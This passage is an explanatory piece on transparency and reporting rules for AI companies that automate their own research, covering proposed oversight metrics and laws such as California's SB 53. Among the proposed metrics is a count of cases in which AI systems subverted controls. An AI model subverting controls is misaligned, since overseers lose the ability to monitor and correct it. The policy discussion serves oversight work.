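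Reporting requires less of developers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how far companies have automated their research and what effect this has. Some are fairly easy to collect, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Others take more work, such as counting cases in which AI systems subverted controls, or reviewing past decisions to see how well oversight worked. No single metric would be enough, but it would be a clear warning if a company used AI in more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

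They recommend that companies begin tracking these measures and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. OpenAI goes further and says the law should require companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. But publishing all the figures could expose trade secrets or individual employees, and help competitors go faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Confidential reports would reduce that risk but leave the public relying on officials to understand them and act. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route, in which the US Congress would subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic.

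Reporting would also not slow the loop by itself, but other measures depend on it, because neither a pause nor a limit can work if nobody outside the company knows what its systems are doing.

Some rules already exist. A January 2026 guide from METR for AI company employees covers California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. A company would use its unreleased models to build its next ones, but some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that a research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the Commission's powers.

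SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some internal use. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The law does not limit how fast they may improve those models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer.
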